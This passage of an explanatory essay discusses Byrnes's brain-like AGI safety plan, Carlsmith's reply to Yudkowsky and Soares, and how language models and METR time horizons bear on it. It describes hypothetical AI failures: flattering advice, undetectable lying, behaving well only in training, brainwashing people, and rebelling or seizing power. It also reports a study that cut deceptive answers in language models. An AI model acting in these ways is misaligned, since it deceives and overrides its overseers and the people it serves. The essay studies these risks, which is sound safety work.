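| Inspect the AGI | The AGI learns about emotions by watching people, and programmers find and label its concepts | The AGI keeps learning, so the labels may stop fitting |
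| Write the concepts by hand | Programmers specify the emotion concepts directly | An emotion concept consists mostly of links to sights, sounds and situations, which the AGI has to learn |

Byrnes leans towards inspection, but in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he warns against relying on it. He says careful study might explain one entry in an AGI's model of the world, but the model would have millions of entries and would keep changing. He adds that a company that kept pausing its AGI to check them would lose to a more careless rival.

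That objection is weaker here, because the programmers would have to find the concepts for only a limited set of emotions. The updating dilemma is harder to avoid, since they would still have to decide whether the labels should keep updating. Inspection may also conflict with the rest of the plan. Byrnes suspects the AGI might need human-like emotions for its love of understanding to turn into pride.

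The second ingredient is a way to make the AGI use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people. Byrnes thinks the only plausible option is to copy the brain, starting with detectors for faces and voices. He would also reward the AGI a little for paying attention to people.

The third ingredient is the social reward itself, and Byrnes's only idea is again to imitate the human arrangement. The AGI could get Sympathy Reward from watching videos, but not Approval Reward, because the people in a video aren't thinking about the AGI. For that, it would have to talk to people who could react to what it did, for example by saying "great!" when it solved a problem. The programmers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval mattered.

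Although he worries about flattery, he still wants the AGI to seek approval from real people, because it is supposed to share its insights with them and because caring what they think can also lead it to respect their wishes. He admits that balancing these motives would be messy.

Byrnes hasn't tested the design in an artificial agent, but others have tried related ideas. In 2019, Bart Bussmann and colleagues built a simple learning agent that used its own learned values to estimate how good another agent's position would be for itself, and gave that estimate some weight in its decisions. In two small simulated worlds, it did less harm to others than an agent without this rule. This is close to Sympathy Reward, but the programmers gave the agent the others' exact locations, so it didn't have to solve the symbol grounding problem.

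In late 2024, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues trained language models to process text about themselves and text about others with more similar internal activity. In a test that gave the models a reason to mislead someone, one model's rate of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2%, and the largest model's fell from 100% to 2.7%. However, the method changes how a model represents people rather than what rewards it. It also blurs a distinction that Byrnes's circuit depends on, because the conspecific flag is supposed to keep other people's feelings separate from one's own.

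### How the plan could fail

An AGI with a strong Sympathy Reward and nothing else would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible. It might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip, or replace people with something that could feel even more pleasure. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, because an AGI that took pride in respecting people's wishes wouldn't want to override them.

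But it might change their wishes instead. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes presents both sides as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist worries that an AGI that followed every social norm could slowly shift the norms until nobody objected to the heroin. The optimist answers that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful AGI could see where its behaviour was leading and disapprove.

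The optimist also argues that some intermediate strength of Sympathy Reward should influence the AGI without taking over, since a strong enough reward would overwhelm everything else and a weak enough one would do nothing. Even the pessimist more or less accepts this, but the safe range could be very narrow. It could also move as the AGI became more capable, since even a weak desire can have huge effects if satisfying it takes almost no effort.

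The AGI might also care about the wrong things. If its detectors missed some people, it could be as indifferent to them as most humans are to bacteria. If the detectors responded to teddy bears, it might spend resources that people needed on the bears. Programmers would have some advantages over evolution, because they could train detectors on far more examples and test them before use.

Even then, the AGI might later change whom it cares about, as people do. Byrnes's gut feeling is that the AGI should care about people and not directly about animals. It would then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to. He thinks most people want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. Anyone who thinks that people treat farm animals badly will find people's wishes a poor safeguard for animals.

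The third danger is that the AGI might behave well only while it could get caught. Humans have roughly equal power, so they can shame one another. A superintelligence might find ways to lie that nobody could detect. If it wanted admiration, it could alter people's brains so that they adored it. Byrnes concludes that pride can persist despite such a difference in power, but only with the right setup. Making an AGI more afraid of getting caught wouldn't help, because a ruthless AGI would wait until it had a better plan.

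Flattery is the most immediate problem, since people would depend on the AGI's advice. Suppose someone asks it for a plan to make superintelligence safe. If it wants to please them now, it will produce a plan that sounds good, whether or not it would work. People can't rely on spotting a bad plan, because even experts disagree about which ones would work. If the AGI instead wants people to be pleased in the long run, its best option could be to take over and brainwash them.

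A reader suggested a different solution, based on *Risk-Averse AIs* by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. An AI that strongly preferred a small, certain payment to a gamble on ruling the world might do honest work for very little. Byrnes replied with an example in which the AI has to advise people on how to stop a dangerous rival AI. It has three options:

- It can rebel, with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance that it gets nothing and the rival destroys it.
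- It can give pleasing advice that won't work. It gets $500 now, but the rival later destroys it.
- It can give honest advice. With probability p, people accept the advice, and the AI gets $500 and survives. Otherwise, it gets nothing and the rival destroys it.

Failure is equally bad whether the AI rebels or gives honest advice, and success is at least as good if it rebels. So honest advice can be the better choice only if p is above 50%. Making the AI more risk-averse doesn't solve this, because it also makes flattery, which brings a guaranteed $500, more attractive.

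The reader answered that p would be close to 100% if people trusted the AI enough to let it act without approval. Byrnes replied that people would then already have let it out of their control. The reader still thought the approach could work but agreed that Byrnes had found a flaw in it. The example shows that a cautious AI has no particular reason to tell the truth, though it doesn't show that risk aversion is useless.

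### Do safe motives have to be human-like?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods won't produce motives anything like ours. Training selects for good behaviour, but it leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to cause that behaviour. A superintelligence with such drives could take over and create the world it would most like, which would be worthless to humans.

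Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, answered them in an essay that year. He thinks strange drives are quite plausible but doubts that they make disaster nearly certain. He agrees that if an AI will reshape the whole future according to its own goals, those goals have to be almost exactly right. But he doesn't think anyone should build an AI like that. He wants AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, and he thinks such AIs leave more room for error.

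An AI that wants certain long-term outcomes has a reason to gain power to bring them about. Carlsmith would rather rely on motives that apply to the AI's own actions. For instance, an honest person may refuse to tell a lie now even if refusing will lead her to tell five lies later. She isn't trying to minimise lying overall, so her honesty gives her no reason to take over the world to prevent it.

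He illustrates the room for error with an invented concept, "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. An AI that cared about schmonesty would be strange, but it would still be safe if the two concepts matched in every situation where lying could help it seize power. People can trust one another even though their ideas of honesty differ slightly. Similarly, an image classifier can make mistakes that no human would make and still recognise nearly every new picture of a cat.

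Carlsmith concedes that an AI with long-term goals might find a way to seize power that its rules don't forbid, or decide that breaking a rule is worth it. It might also behave well in training only to mislead its developers. He adds that strange concepts make all of this harder to predict, and that an AI that could destroy the world needs to be far more reliable than an image classifier. He calls relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives "extremely dangerous", and hopes that less powerful AIs can help people find a better approach.

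He is right that a strange AI won't necessarily be catastrophic, because an AI can differ from humans in many ways without differing in the ways that matter. But he doesn't show that training will produce a concept close enough to honesty, or that the AI will give that concept enough weight.

Despite their different starting points, Carlsmith and Byrnes both want to combine goals about the future with motives that apply to actions, and both worry that an AI pursuing the goals will find a way around the motives. Byrnes uses human drives as a source of ideas but doesn't insist on copying them. The two disagree mostly about what we can learn from today's AIs. Carlsmith takes some comfort from how well these AIs behave in new situations, and points out that they learn human concepts such as honesty early in training. A brain-like AGI that learned from scratch wouldn't necessarily care about honesty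 or anything close to it, so its programmers would first have to find a reward function that made it care.

In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (June 2026), Byrnes looked for truth on both sides but still thought there were good reasons to expect superintelligence to scheme against people unless someone made a breakthrough.

### Language models

Most language models first learn to predict human text, and then developers use reinforcement learning to reward them for things like helpful answers or working code. The first stage seems to resemble how the cortex learns in Byrnes's account, which is by predicting its inputs. The rewards in the second stage seem to resemble those that the Steering Subsystem sends.

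Byrnes thinks the first comparison is misleading. Predicting that a neighbour is about to shout doesn't make a person shout. But a language model outputs its prediction, so when it learns what a person would write next, it also learns to write it. He calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says nothing in biology works that way, even when people copy those they admire.

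Imitating people could explain why chatbots are often considerate without having a compassion circuit. If someone asks a chatbot to fix the memory leaks in a program, it usually won't delete all the code, because a human programmer wouldn't. Byrnes accepts that imitation can make language models safer, but he thinks it also prevents them from going far beyond what people already know how to do. An AGI that learned mainly from rewards wouldn't be limited in this way, but it would also lack the safety benefit of imitation.

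If Byrnes is right, his claim that all motives come from a reward function applies to brains but not to these models, at least in the first stage of their training. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of that training, which should make Byrnes less sure that the models' abilities come mostly from imitation. The reader added that an optimist would expect a system that began by imitating people to keep human-like goals even as it became more capable. On Byrnes's view, more reinforcement learning should make the models more ruthless.

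Language models also make one part of the symbol grounding problem easier. Carlsmith notes that researchers often find concepts inside these models that people can understand, though the researchers may mostly report the ones they recognise. Programmers can also describe good behaviour in words and use another model to score it, which genes cannot do. But a score based on words can still reward an AI for seeming honest, so the problem with Hugh remains.

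Byrnes doesn't expect language models to become AGI. In January 2026, he said that current models fell "wildly, comically short" of being able to found a company and grow it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He said they can do some of the narrower tasks but need people to keep the project on track, which he compared to human companies needing angels to step in and assign the work.

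METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a related measure called the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though it later corrected an error that had inflated recent results by up to 20%. By May 2026, it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

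Sixteen hours is a tiny fraction of the time it takes to build a company, so these results don't refute Byrnes. But Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026 that horizons were doubling about every four months. Suppose building a company takes five years of 2,000 working hours each, or 10,000 hours in total. That is 625 times as long as 16 hours, or a little over nine doublings. If horizons kept doubling at that rate, they would reach 10,000 hours in just over three years.

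This is only a rough extrapolation. The trend may not continue, and METR's tasks are mostly self-contained technical problems with clear criteria for success, unlike the work of running a company. Still, Byrnes's example describes a gap in January 2026 and gives little reason to expect it to last. If language models close that gap, the first AGI will have learned to imitate people before anyone rewards it. Its programmers would then need rewards that preserve the decent behaviour it has learned, rather than produce it from scratch.
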